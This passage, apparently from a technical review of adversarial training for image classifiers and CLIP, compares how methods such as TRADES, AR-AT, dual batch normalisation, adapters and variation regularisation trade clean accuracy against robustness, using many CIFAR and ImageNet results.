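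Waseda and colleagues applied the same changes to TRADES and added a label loss on adversarial images. Clean accuracy rose from 81.25% to 85.62%, while AutoAttack accuracy stayed at about 48.5%. Clean accuracy was only 82.13% without the stop-gradient and 80.90% without separate normalisation, so nearly all of the gain required both. The complete version performed about as well as Cui and colleagues' two-network method. Waseda and colleagues suggest this is because using two networks also separates normalisation and limits how much the outputs for adversarial images influence those for clean images.

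With these parts in place, the weight on the clean loss matters less. In AR-AT, raising that weight from 0.1 to 1, with the adversarial weight fixed at 1, increased clean accuracy from 87.55% to 88.91% and reduced PGD accuracy from 52.27% to 51.75%. Lowering the adversarial weight to 0.1 reduced PGD accuracy more, to 46.73%. By default, AR-AT sets the adversarial weight to the previous epoch's accuracy on clean training images and the clean weight to one minus that accuracy, so the clean weight falls as the network gets more accurate on those images.

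### Robust Alignment training

More recently, Wang and Liu (2025) questioned whether a network's outputs should stay the same under attack at all. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, they found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network moved the logits less, on average, than failed ones. They conclude that training had put too much emphasis on keeping the outputs for difficult images constant, and that the attacks succeeded because of where the decision boundary ended up. A simpler possible explanation is that images close to the boundary need only a small change in their logits to cross it.

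Their remedy is to train the model so that its output changes in proportion to the distance moved from the clean image towards the attacked one. Halfway along that path, the output should have changed half as much as it does at the end. TRADES instead trains the model to keep its output constant along the whole path.

*Robust Alignment* extends this idea. It starts with an experiment on boundary images, defined as those that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255 can change. Weakening the training attack on these images, or dropping it entirely, had almost no effect on robust accuracy, though it did affect clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness sharply. The method therefore makes two changes to adversarial training:

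1. It uses a weaker attack on boundary images.
2. It creates two randomly modified copies of each image, for example by cropping, and attacks both. It then blends the two attacked copies and trains the network so that its output on the blend matches the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies.

The basic version builds on adversarial-only training. Clean images enter mainly through the second change, which makes it closer to a penalty than to an extra label loss on clean images.

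Averaged over three runs with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the method reached 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack. The earlier method with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the same comparison, which also trains for consistent outputs across modified copies, reached 83.42% and 47.72%. The newer method led by 1.8 points under 100-step PGD but by 0.2 points under AutoAttack, which is no larger than the variation between runs.

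A second comparison gives better evidence because it adds the two changes to the code of an existing strong method, ReBAT. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.13% to 56.92% and AutoAttack accuracy from 27.60% to 28.08%. The gains are small, but both measures improve, so the modified version is preferable at any attack rate.

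### Results under AutoAttack and equal tuning

The following results all come from 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

| Method | Results from | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only | *Robust Alignment* | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Adversarial-only | Waseda and colleagues | 83.77% | 42.42% |
| TRADES | *Robust Alignment* | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| TRADES | Waseda and colleagues | 81.25% | 48.54% |
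| Two networks | Waseda and colleagues | 85.50% | 49.26% |
| AR-AT | Waseda and colleagues | 87.93% | 49.19% |
| Robust Alignment training | *Robust Alignment* | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| Conflict-aware, γ = 0.8 | Xue and colleagues | 86.59% | 35.17% |

Two papers report robust accuracy for adversarial-only training, and their results differ by 4.3 points. TRADES beats it by 0.9 points in one paper and by 6.1 in the other. Details of the training setup can therefore matter as much as the choice of objective. A new method that beats a weak version of adversarial-only training by five points may have no advantage over a well-tuned one.

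Waseda and colleagues ran TRADES, MART and the two-network method at their default settings but tuned AR-AT's penalty weight for each network size, which may explain some of AR-AT's lead. Still, AR-AT and the two-network method had 4 to 7 points more clean accuracy than TRADES at about the same AutoAttack accuracy. That gap is larger than the difference between the two papers' clean accuracy figures for the same method. The two-network result is particularly credible because a second team reproduced it.

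In this table, Robust Alignment training has lower clean and robust accuracy than both methods, and its published comparisons with 14 other methods include neither of them. On CIFAR-100, the two-network method had 67.33% clean and 23.94% AutoAttack accuracy, against 58.53% and 25.65% for Robust Alignment training. If these figures are directly comparable, Robust Alignment training is more accurate overall only when attackers alter more than 84% of inputs. A fair ranking would require running all of these methods in the same code with equal tuning effort.

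The gains also vary between networks and datasets. In a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, AR-AT had 90.81% clean and 51.19% AutoAttack accuracy, while the two-network method had 88.28% and 52.49%, so AR-AT is more accurate overall unless attackers alter more than about two thirds of inputs. On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the two-network method became unstable at its default learning rate. With a lower rate it reached 80.80% clean and 50.42% AutoAttack accuracy, while adversarial-only training did better on both, with 84.58% and 52.25%.

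### Weighting two teachers in a vision-language model

The weight matters just as much in some larger models. CLIP, a vision-language model, learns to match images with text and can classify an image by comparing it with written labels. In *MMT-ARD*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller CLIP model, the student, to imitate two larger ones, the teachers. An adversarially trained teacher supplied the target outputs for attacked images, and an ordinary teacher supplied them for clean images. The loss on clean images therefore compares the student's output with the ordinary teacher's output instead of with a label.

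In one study, researchers varied the ratio between the weights on the clean and adversarial losses and measured accuracy on ImageNet under PGD. The robust accuracies match the ones they report elsewhere for a perturbation limit of 2/255.

| Adversarial-to-clean weight ratio | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.14% | 11.54% |
| 2 | 71.26% | 16.18% |
| 3 | 69.88% | 18.76% |
| 4 | 68.72% | 21.84% |
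| 6 | 63.88% | 34.42% |
| 7 | 63.74% | 34.44% |
| 23 | 62.88% | 34.60% |
| Adversarial teacher only | 61.96% | 34.56% |

Most of the change happens between ratios of 4 and 6, where robust accuracy rises by 12.6 points and clean accuracy falls by 4.8. Beyond 6, more adversarial weight lowers clean accuracy and adds almost no robustness. Li and colleagues chose 6 as the best balance. By the break-even formula, a ratio of 6 gives the highest expected accuracy of these settings if attackers alter between 29% and 85% of inputs, while equal weights are best if they alter less than 16%.

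A small clean term helped even when training prioritized robustness. At a ratio of 23, the student did slightly better on both measures than with the adversarial teacher alone. The match with the usual TRADES weight of 6 is a coincidence, because the TRADES weight multiplies a penalty between two outputs of one network, while the ratio here compares two separate imitation losses.

Li and colleagues' final method sets each image's weights according to the two teachers' confidence. It reached 63.48% clean and 34.78% robust accuracy, about the same as the fixed ratio of 6, so the adaptive rule's main benefit is avoiding the search for a good ratio. Their headline gain of 4.32 points in robust accuracy compares 49.34% with a baseline of 45.02%, but they list the same baseline at 49.00% in their main results, which reduces the gain to 0.34 points. They did not test with AutoAttack, so the robust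 accuracies could be too high, and the best ratio could change under a stronger attack.

### The same weight in certified training

Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that covers every permitted input. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to text classifiers, where an attacker may replace any word with a similar one. A typical film review in the paper's data has about 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to check individually.

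Their method, interval bound propagation, gives each number in the network a range instead of a single value. If a unit computes 2a − b, with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 4. Passing such ranges through all the layers produces an upper bound on the loss for every permitted review at once. The objective is

(1 − κ) × clean loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

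This has the same form as the weighted average of clean and adversarial loss, with κ as the adversarial share. But κ does not correspond to the share of attacked inputs, because the bound can be much higher than the true worst-case loss. This happens because the ranges don't account for how numbers depend on each other. For example, if a and b are always equal, a − b is always 0, but calculating it from a separate range of 0 to 1 for each gives a range of −1 to 1.

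Jia and colleagues therefore change the weight during training. They start with κ = 0 and no permitted substitutions, which is ordinary training on the clean loss. They then gradually raise κ to a chosen maximum while widening the ranges to cover all substitutions, and continue training at the final values. On film reviews, the resulting models had 75% accuracy under adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on additional altered reviews.

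## Keeping clean and adversarial data apart in one model

A network trained on both losses normally processes clean and attacked images with the same parameters. Some of its drop in accuracy may come from this sharing rather than from the losses. Researchers have tested this by giving each kind of image a few parameters of its own while sharing the rest of the network. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but someone must then decide which parameters to use on each new image.

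### Batch normalisation and the two-domain hypothesis

Batch normalisation, which Xie and Yuille blamed for the weak robustness of networks trained on mixed images, transforms the value of each feature inside a network, for example the response to a particular texture:

output = scale × (value − mean) / standard deviation + offset

The mean and standard deviation are the batch statistics described earlier, and the scale and offset are ordinary parameters that training adjusts.

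Suppose a feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on attacked ones. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. Normalization, before any learned scaling, then turns a typical clean value of 1 into −0.53 and a typical attacked value of 3 into +0.53. With separate statistics for clean and attacked images, both would become 0. Later layers in the mixed network therefore receive two groups of values, neither centred on 0.

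Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and attacked images come from two different domains, so a single set of statistics describes neither. To test this, they gave each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers, shared everything else, and trained on the full mixture of clean and attacked ImageNet images. Using the adversarial layers, the network had 38.3% accuracy against the 2,000-step attack, nearly as high as when they trained without clean images. Using the clean layers, it had 79.3% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% for ordinary training.

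The shared part of the network still has to learn from attacked images. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on attacked images and retrained just its batch normalisation layers on clean images, which raised clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they instead retrained the normalisation layers of an ordinary network on attacked images, its accuracy under attack was 0%.

### The choice of mode at test time

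The same network reached the 38.3% and the 79.3% in different modes. In the adversarial mode, clean accuracy was only 64.4%. The defender has to pick a mode without knowing whether an image has been altered. A detector could make the choice, but an attacker could then try to fool the detector as well.

Using the wrong normalisation mode can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with separate batch normalisation for clean and adversarial data. The clean mode had 94.91% accuracy on clean images and 0.10% under AutoAttack, while the adversarial mode had 82.77% and 46.19%. By the break-even formula, a defender who must use one mode for every image would do better with the adversarial mode if attackers alter more than 21% of inputs.

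The same network with shared normalisation had 88.06% clean accuracy and 7.03% accuracy under AutoAttack. At every attack rate, one of the two separate modes has a higher expected accuracy than the shared network, so separation helps even a defender who never switches modes.

The shared network looked much better under ten-step PGD, with 49.75% accuracy. This casts doubt on the earlier suggestion that clean images do little harm to robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because much of the evidence for it comes from PGD tests.

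### Statistics or learned parameters

Separate batch normalisation gives clean and adversarial images their own means and standard deviations, and also their own scales and offsets. According to the two-domain hypothesis, the benefit comes from the separate statistics. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested the two parts separately on ImageNet at 4/255. A 50-layer network with shared statistics but separate scales and offsets was as robust as one with fully separate batch normalisation, with robust accuracy above 34%. When the scales and offsets were shared too, robust accuracy fell to almost zero.

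It also fell to almost zero under group normalisation, which never mixes the statistics of clean and adversarial data and had solved the problem for Xie and Yuille. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their stronger attack, which accepts any wrong label instead of aiming for a particular one. The two-step attack they used in training may also be a reason, since Xie and Yuille's batch-normalised mixture network also failed after training against short attacks.

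Zhang and colleagues' 2024 study separated each part in turn on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Parts kept separate | Mode | Trained and tested at 8/255 | Trained and tested at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.06% / 7.03% | 93.70% / 0.48% |
| Statistics, scale and offset | Adversarial | 82.77% / 46.19% | 61.84% / 23.14% |
| Statistics, scale and offset | Clean | 94.91% / 0.10% | 94.18% / 0.00% |
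| Scale and offset | Adversarial | 81.86% / 44.63% | 60.02% / 23.43% |
| Statistics | Adversarial | 85.49% / 42.96% | 55.91% / 10.64% |
| Statistics | Clean | 89.22% / 42.95% | 86.35% / 0.00% |

At 16/255, separate scales and offsets account for the whole gain in robustness, while separate statistics alone recover less than half of it. At 8/255, either change alone prevents the collapse.

In the last row, where only the statistics are separate, the clean mode did surprisingly well at 8/255, with 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% accuracy under AutoAttack. This network has the highest expected accuracy in the table if attackers alter between 12% and 67% of inputs. Its two modes are about equally robust, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. The advantage disappears at 16/255.

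Two further experiments are evidence against the two-domain hypothesis. In the first, Zhang and colleagues swapped the normalisation layers during training at 16/255, so that attacked images used statistics from clean ones and vice versa. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40%, compared with 22.51% without the swap. If the two sets of statistics were incompatible, the swap should have reduced accuracy far more.

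The second concerns the evidence for the hypothesis. Xie and Yuille had found large differences between the statistics of the clean and adversarial layers. But the two sets of layers also had different scales and offsets, which alter the values that reach later layers. When Zhang and colleagues used the same scales and offsets for both kinds of image, the difference in statistics nearly vanished. They also found that random noise shifted an ordinary network's statistics about as much as an attack of the same size, although the network's accuracy was 86.6% under noise and zero under attack.

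They instead propose a two-task hypothesis, that clean accuracy and robustness are different tasks and a network needs some parameters for each. To support it, they kept all normalisation shared and gave the network two final layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. At 16/255, the adversarial final layer had 16.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.48% for the fully shared network and 23% with separate normalisation.

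Adding a KL penalty between the clean and attacked outputs, as TRADES does, also prevented the collapse in robustness, without separate parameters. With only the two label losses, the fully shared network had 93.70% clean accuracy and 0.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. The penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy to 23.60% and lowered clean accuracy to 68.86%. Both figures are higher than those for the adversarial mode of separate normalisation, and the shared network has only one mode. The collapse therefore depends on the loss as well as on the sharing.

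### Networks without normalisation

If batch normalisation causes the problem, removing it should help. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) uses networks that standardise each layer's weights instead of its features, which keeps the signals in a stable range without batch statistics. The training loss weights clean and attacked images equally.

On ImageNet at 8/255, a 50-layer normaliser-free network trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images had 74.06% clean accuracy and 9.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. A batch-normalised network trained on the same mixture had 59.28% and 6.23%, and ordinary training gave 76.06% and 0%. The normaliser-free network is more accurate overall than the ordinarily trained one if attackers alter more than 18% of inputs. A normaliser-free network trained only on clean images had no robustness, so the design alone gives no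 protection.

The paper also compares this approach with separate batch normalisation in a 26-layer network. Each image is run through both batch-normalisation modes, and the logits are combined in a weighted average to avoid an all-or-nothing choice of mode. With 90% of the weight on the adversarial mode, clean accuracy was 57.08% and accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD from AutoAttack was 6.27%. The normaliser-free network had similar accuracy under attack (6.34%) but 70.13% clean accuracy, and it needed only one pass per image.

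These results do not settle why batch normalisation is harmful. Instance normalisation also avoids mixing clean and adversarial statistics, because it calculates them separately for each image. Yet the 26-layer network reached only 56.78% clean accuracy with it, compared with 52.65% with batch normalisation and 70.13% without normalisation. Mixed statistics can therefore explain only a small part of the gain from removing batch normalisation.

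The robustness results are also less certain than the clean accuracy. The AutoAttack figures come from a fast version that runs only two of the four attacks, and Rebuffi and colleagues report that removing batch normalisation reduces robustness against stronger attacks.

### Setting the weight after training

A developer who doesn't know the attack rate in advance would normally have to train one network for each candidate weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, train a single network that takes the weight as an input. For each training image:

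1. The method draws an adversarial weight at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.
2. Small added layers convert this weight into a multiplier and an offset for every feature.
3. The loss combines the clean and adversarial losses using the same weight.

The user can then change the weight at test time. On SVHN, one network had 94.43% clean and 62.16% robust accuracy at its most robust setting, and 97.07% clean and 37.32% robust accuracy at the setting with the highest clean accuracy. The two settings break even in overall accuracy when about 10% of inputs are adversarial. At weights not used in training, such as 0.25 and 0.7, the network performed about as well as networks trained for those weights.

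This control worked properly only with separate normalisation, in which images with a weight of zero used one set of normalisation layers and all other images used a second set. With shared normalisation, changing the weight from 1 to 0.1 left robust accuracy between 61.81% and 62.62% and clean accuracy below 94%, so the network had in effect learned one compromise between the two, regardless of its extra input.

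The choice of training weights also matters. In *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of network with different sets of weights. Clean accuracy varied by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22. With some sets, the network had no robustness at a weight of zero.

Kundu and colleagues' alternative, FLOAT, trains only the two extremes, clean and adversarial. Clean images use the network's ordinary parameters, and attacked images use the same parameters with random noise added. The network learns how much noise to add in each layer. At test time, the user scales the noise up for robustness or down for clean accuracy. Kundu and colleagues report up to about 6 points more clean accuracy and 10 points more robust accuracy than the earlier method, with training up to 1.43 times as fast.

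Wang and colleagues tested their network only with FGSM and three iterative gradient attacks. Zhang and colleagues' shared network shows how far accuracy under such attacks can exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, so Wang and colleagues' settings may be less robust than they appear.

### Adapters and blended tokens

The separate part of a network can be very small. Rebuffi and colleagues used a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together with an extra learned vector called the classification token. They gave the network two classification tokens, one for clean images and one for attacked ones. The second token adds 768 parameters to a network of 86 million. Small components like these, which switch a shared network between tasks, are called adapters.

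On ImageNet at 4/255, with equal weights on the two losses, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.64% | 0% |
| Adversarial-only | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| Both losses, everything shared | 82.37% | 0% |
| Both losses, separate tokens, clean mode | 83.56% | 0.01% |
| Both losses, separate tokens, robust mode | 77.69% | 49.87% |

The network did not become robust at all without the second token. Adding the token made the clean mode more accurate than an ordinarily trained network, so training on attacked images can improve clean accuracy when clean and attacked images each have some parameters of their own. Clean accuracy also improved on smaller datasets, rising on CIFAR-10 from 94.63% to 97.07% with training attacks of 2/255.

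Separation also changed the effect of the loss weight. Lowering the weight on the clean loss from 1 to 0.4 improved both the clean mode and the robust mode. At 0.4, the clean mode reached 83.76% clean accuracy and the robust mode reached 52.19% accuracy under PGD. Within this range, the developer trades one kind of accuracy for the other by choosing the token rather than by changing the weight.

Adversarial-only training still gave the strongest protection, with 54.15% accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack. The robust mode had 49.55% accuracy under the same combination and 78.25% on clean data. If the clean mode has no robustness, it is best when attackers alter fewer than 10% of inputs, the robust mode is best between 10% and 23%, and adversarial-only training is best above 23%.

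The defender can also blend the clean and adversarial tokens. The classification token is a list of numbers, so a weighted average of the two versions gives a network that behaves somewhere between the two modes. Clean accuracy rose from 78.25% with the adversarial token to 81.49% with an equal blend and 83.69% with a blend of 90% clean and 10% adversarial, while robustness fell smoothly. Averaging the predictions of the two modes gave a better trade-off but takes twice as much computation.

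Blending works here because nearly all the parameters are shared. Separately trained networks can solve the same problem with completely different parameters, and averaging those parameters may produce a network that doesn't solve it. When Rebuffi and colleagues averaged an ordinary network with a separately trained adversarial one, an equal blend had 0.14% clean accuracy, and a blend with 90% of the weight on the adversarial network had only 28.72%.

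### Merging separate learners

Generalist, the framework behind *Generalist++*, avoids this failure by repeatedly merging the networks during training. One learner trains on clean images and another on attacked ones. At intervals, the method averages their parameters into a global learner, and both continue training from that average, which keeps them from drifting far apart. The developer deploys only the global learner and so doesn't have to choose a mode.

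The time between merges is what separates this method from ordinary mixed training. Suppose both learners start from parameters θ and take one gradient step of size η, with gradients g for the clean loss and h for the adversarial loss. Averaging them with weight q on the adversarial learner gives

(1 − q) × (θ − ηg) + q × (θ − ηh) = θ − η × ((1 − q)g + qh)

Merging the two learners after every step would gain nothing, because it is exactly equivalent to taking one step on the weighted average of the two losses. With many steps between merges, each learner can train on its own loss for a while, with its own learning rate and training methods. But if the interval is too long, the learners may drift so far apart that their average no longer works. This approach still requires choosing a merging weight, which plays much the same role as the weight on the losses.

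### Separate classes for attacked examples

Another way to reduce the conflict is to separate the labels instead of the parameters. A classifier with ten classes gets ten more, so that an unaltered image of a dog is labeled "dog" and an attacked one "attacked dog". At test time, either answer counts as "dog". The network no longer has to give the two images the same output, and the defender does not need to know which images are attacked.

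The extra classes can't help where a clean image of one class and an attacked image of another are identical. In the two-point problem of Stutz and colleagues, the attack moves each point onto the other. Suppose the input 0 occurs 30% of the time and the two losses have equal weights. At the input 0, training puts a weight of 0.15 on the correct class 2 and 0.35 on "attacked 1". The classifier therefore predicts class 1 at both points and is wrong on 30% of clean inputs, as it was without the extra classes. Any benefit must come from cases where clean and attacked images differ but training a network to treat them alike is hard.

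### One network for many attack strengths

In September 2026, Hou and Liu described a network that takes the attack limit, instead of the loss weight, as its extra input. They also varied how often training drew clean images, and split the remaining images equally among attacks at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on clean images and under 20-step PGD at 8/255, with the extra input set to match the attack each time.

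| Share of clean images in training | 18-layer network: clean / attacked | Wide 28-layer network: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.08% / 43.45% | 94.19% / 48.27% |
| 33% | 92.77% / 44.85% | 94.56% / 46.63% |
| 43% | 93.85% / 45.16% | 94.35% / 45.36% |
| 50% | 93.62% / 44.23% | 94.91% / 43.71% |

More clean images generally raised clean accuracy in both networks. Robust accuracy fell steadily in the wide network, by 4.6 points in total, while in the smaller one it rose by 1.7 points and then fell slightly. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 4.2 points in the smaller network and 3.2 in the wide one, while robust accuracy fluctuated by about a point or less. A developer therefore cannot carry over the best share of clean images from one network to another.

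The network also depends on correct information about the attack. With its attack-strength input set to "no attack", the 18-layer network had 93.85% clean accuracy but only 11.68% under PGD at 8/255. If attackers use only 8/255, fixing the attack-strength input at that value is better once they alter more than 16% of examples.

Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the 18-layer network's accuracy fell to 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for adversarial-only training. The wide network's accuracy was 24.47%, compared with 37.51%. The lead that Hou and Liu's network had under PGD therefore came from the weaker test, and is not sound evidence against the idea that leaving out clean images gives the best resistance to the training attack. Their network does have higher clean accuracy, so with the input fixed at 8/255, the 18-layer version is more accurate overall than adversarial-only training if attackers alter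 fewer than 36% of inputs.

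## The adversarial loss as natural-data term: resisting unseen attacks

Developers seldom know which attack a network will face, and training against one attack gives little protection against others. Some methods therefore try to make the network's outputs stable under attacks in general. They replace the clean loss in the natural-data term with an adversarial loss, which trains the network to label attacked images correctly, and add a penalty on how far an attack can move the outputs. On CIFAR-10, one such method raised union accuracy over four attacks from 1.24% to 31.27%, although the network trained on only one of them. The penalty probably accounts for most of the gain, because it also helps when the clean loss stays in the objective.

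### Why protection against one attack does not transfer

The adversarial loss limits errors only for the changes an attack is permitted to make, and different attacks permit very different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change all of them at once, for a total ℓ2 change of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. Training against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 never includes a change that large. But an ℓ2 attacker with that limit can change a single number by 0.5, which is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Warping can exceed both limits, because moving a sharp edge between black and white by half a pixel changes each value along the edge by about 0.5.

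In 2022, Dai and colleagues defined an attacker as "unforeseen" if it can use every perturbation allowed in training and others as well. The training loss is then only a lower bound on the loss under attack, which could be far higher.

Two attacks can also differ when they measure perturbation size with the same norm. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 PGD and tracked its accuracy under both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which also uses ℓ2 but optimises a different loss. At times accuracy rose against one attack and fell against the other. They also trained a classifier to identify which of nine attacks had produced a perturbation. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, so the attacks leave distinguishable patterns.

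Training on a new attack can weaken a network's protection against others. In 2025, Dai and colleagues took a network trained on ℓ2 attacks and trained it for ten more epochs on image warping alone. Its accuracy against warping rose from 2.08% to 54.5%, but its accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.45% against ℓ2 attacks and from 28.41% to 6.09% against ℓ∞ attacks, which it had never trained on.

### Variation regularisation

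The method that Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 is called variation regularisation. Let h(x) be the network's logits for an input x. The objective is

adversarial loss + λ × maximum of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ over x′ and x″ in S(x)

where the bars denote Euclidean distance. The second term is the variation, the greatest distance between the outputs for any two permitted versions of the same image. To estimate it, PGD starts from two random points in the permitted set and moves both so that their logits get further apart. The search does not use the label, unlike the attack in logit pairing. The clean image only marks the centre of the set.

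The adversarial loss has to teach the labels, because constant outputs would make the variation zero.

The penalty is based on a bound on the gap between the loss under an unforeseen test attack and the loss under the training attack. This gap is at most a constant times the variation over the test attacker's set. The developer cannot measure that variation without knowing the test attack, so the argument needs an "expansion function" to bound it using the variation over the training attacker's set.

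Whether such a function exists depends on the network and the attacks. If the logits are a linear function of the input, doubling the radius of an ℓ2 attack doubles the variation, so limiting it for small changes also limits it for larger ones. In ordinary training, by contrast, the permitted set contains only the clean image, so the variation is zero for every network and can't be used to predict the variation under an attack.

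No proof covers deep networks, so the researchers measured 315 saved versions of 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Variation under image warping was at most 1.29 times the variation under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. With ℓ2 training attacks at 0.5, the multiple reached 14.32. The predictions can be very loose. For one ℓ2-trained network, the method predicted a loss of up to 18.52 under ℓ∞ attacks, but the measured loss was 2.65.

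The next table gives results for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 attacks of up to 0.5. The union covers that attack, a larger ℓ2 attack, an ℓ∞ attack at 12/255, warping and colour shifts.

| Weight λ on variation | Clean accuracy | Seen ℓ2 attack | Seen attack or warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| 0.25 | 87.49% | 68.66% | 10.78% | 6.11% |
| 0.5 | 85.75% | 68.93% | 20.13% | 9.25% |
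| 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

A weight of 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by one point and raises union accuracy by 5.8 points. By the break-even formula, that is worthwhile if attackers who can pick the most damaging of these attacks alter more than 15% of inputs. Over three training runs, union accuracy averaged 0.52% without the penalty and 5.93% with it, a gain far larger than the differences between runs.

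The drop in clean accuracy depends on the training attack. When the same network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the strongest penalty raised union accuracy from 2.48% to 12.59% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%. The gain and the loss then balance when about 50% of inputs are attacked. All of these networks also remain easy to fool if the attacker can choose any method. A network trained on all the test attacks reached 27.23% union accuracy and 77.81% clean accuracy.

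### A broader training attack

Another approach is to train on an attack that can make many kinds of change. Perceptual adversarial training, introduced by Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi, limits how far the attacker can change an image as measured by LPIPS, which compares two images by their features inside a neural network and matches human judgement more closely than pixel differences do. The training uses only the adversarial loss.

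Dai and colleagues added their penalty to this method in a 50-layer network, and measured union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping and colour attacks.

| LPIPS limit | Weight λ | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | Warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 31.4% | 44.9% | 24.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 28.8% |

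Doubling the limit and adding the penalty each raised union accuracy a lot, but the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and the larger limit lowered it by 15. The second row is more accurate overall than the third unless attackers alter more than 82% of inputs. At the larger limit, the penalty added only one point of union accuracy, perhaps because the training attack already covered most of what the test attacks could do. The penalty also weakened protection against some attacks while strengthening it against others. At the smaller limit, it lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ changes by 7.4 points.

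### A bound on the gap between two attacks

The 2022 bound requires the test attacker's set to contain the training set. In 2025, Dai and colleagues proved a bound without that condition:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ × average of (d₁ + d₂) + D

It holds with probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of n sample images. Its parts are:

- L₁ and L₂ are one network's expected losses under two attacks, with L₁ the larger.
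- d₁ and d₂ are the greatest distances that the two attacks can move an image's logits from their clean position. The bound averages their sum over the sample.
- M₁ is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the logits. For cross-entropy it is √2.
- D is an allowance for using a sample in place of the whole data distribution. It equals M₂ × √(log(2/ρ) / 2n), where M₂ is the highest possible loss.

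The proof first bounds the difference between the losses on two attacked versions of an image by M₁ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances from each version's logits to the clean logits. Each of these is at most the greatest distance the corresponding attack can produce. The term D then comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sample averages.

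If one attack can move the logits by 0.5 on average and the other by 1.5, the losses can differ by at most √2 × 2, or 2.83, plus D. With 10,000 images, a highest loss of 5 and a 5% chance that the bound fails, D is about 0.07. A strict use of Hoeffding's inequality doubles D, because the difference between two losses can be positive or negative, but D is still small compared with 2.83.

The assumptions don't quite fit either of the usual losses. Cross-entropy is unbounded, and the error count is bounded but jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite M₁. Capped cross-entropy satisfies both conditions. The sample must also be independent of the network, which rules out its training images.

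The important limitation for a developer is that training can shrink only the distance for the seen attack. The distance for the unseen attack stays in the bound, so a penalty on the seen attack helps only if the two distances tend to fall together. They did in one experiment, which continued training on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs. The combined distance under ℓ2 and warping attacks rose along with the gap between union loss and clean loss, and the penalty kept both the distance and the gap lower throughout.

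The bound also gives no reason to prefer an adversarial loss over a clean one. The same three steps, applied to one attack and the clean image, show that

loss under the unseen attack ≤ clean loss + M₁ × average distance for the unseen attack

apart from the sampling allowance. The clean loss is never higher than the adversarial loss, and this version contains one distance where the other has two, so it is always at least as tight. A corollary in the 2025 study has the same form for the union of two attacks. The mathematics supports keeping the outputs close together, whichever loss teaches the labels.

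### Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation

The method that follows from the bound adds the seen attack's distance to the adversarial loss. It resembles variation regularisation, but it always measures distance from the output on the clean image. If a network's single output were 0 on the clean image and ranged from −1 to 3 over the permitted set, the new penalty would be 3 and the variation would be 4. In general, the variation is between one and two times the new penalty, so the two methods differ mainly in the search, which now moves one image instead of two.

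Dai and colleagues tested it in a wide 28-layer network trained on ℓ2 attacks, with a weight of 1 on the penalty.

| CIFAR-10 test | Adversarial-only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.17% | 89.43% |
| ℓ2 attack (seen) | 69.70% | 69.84% |
| ℓ∞ attack | 28.41% | 34.00% |
| Colour shifts | 44.94% | 65.46% |
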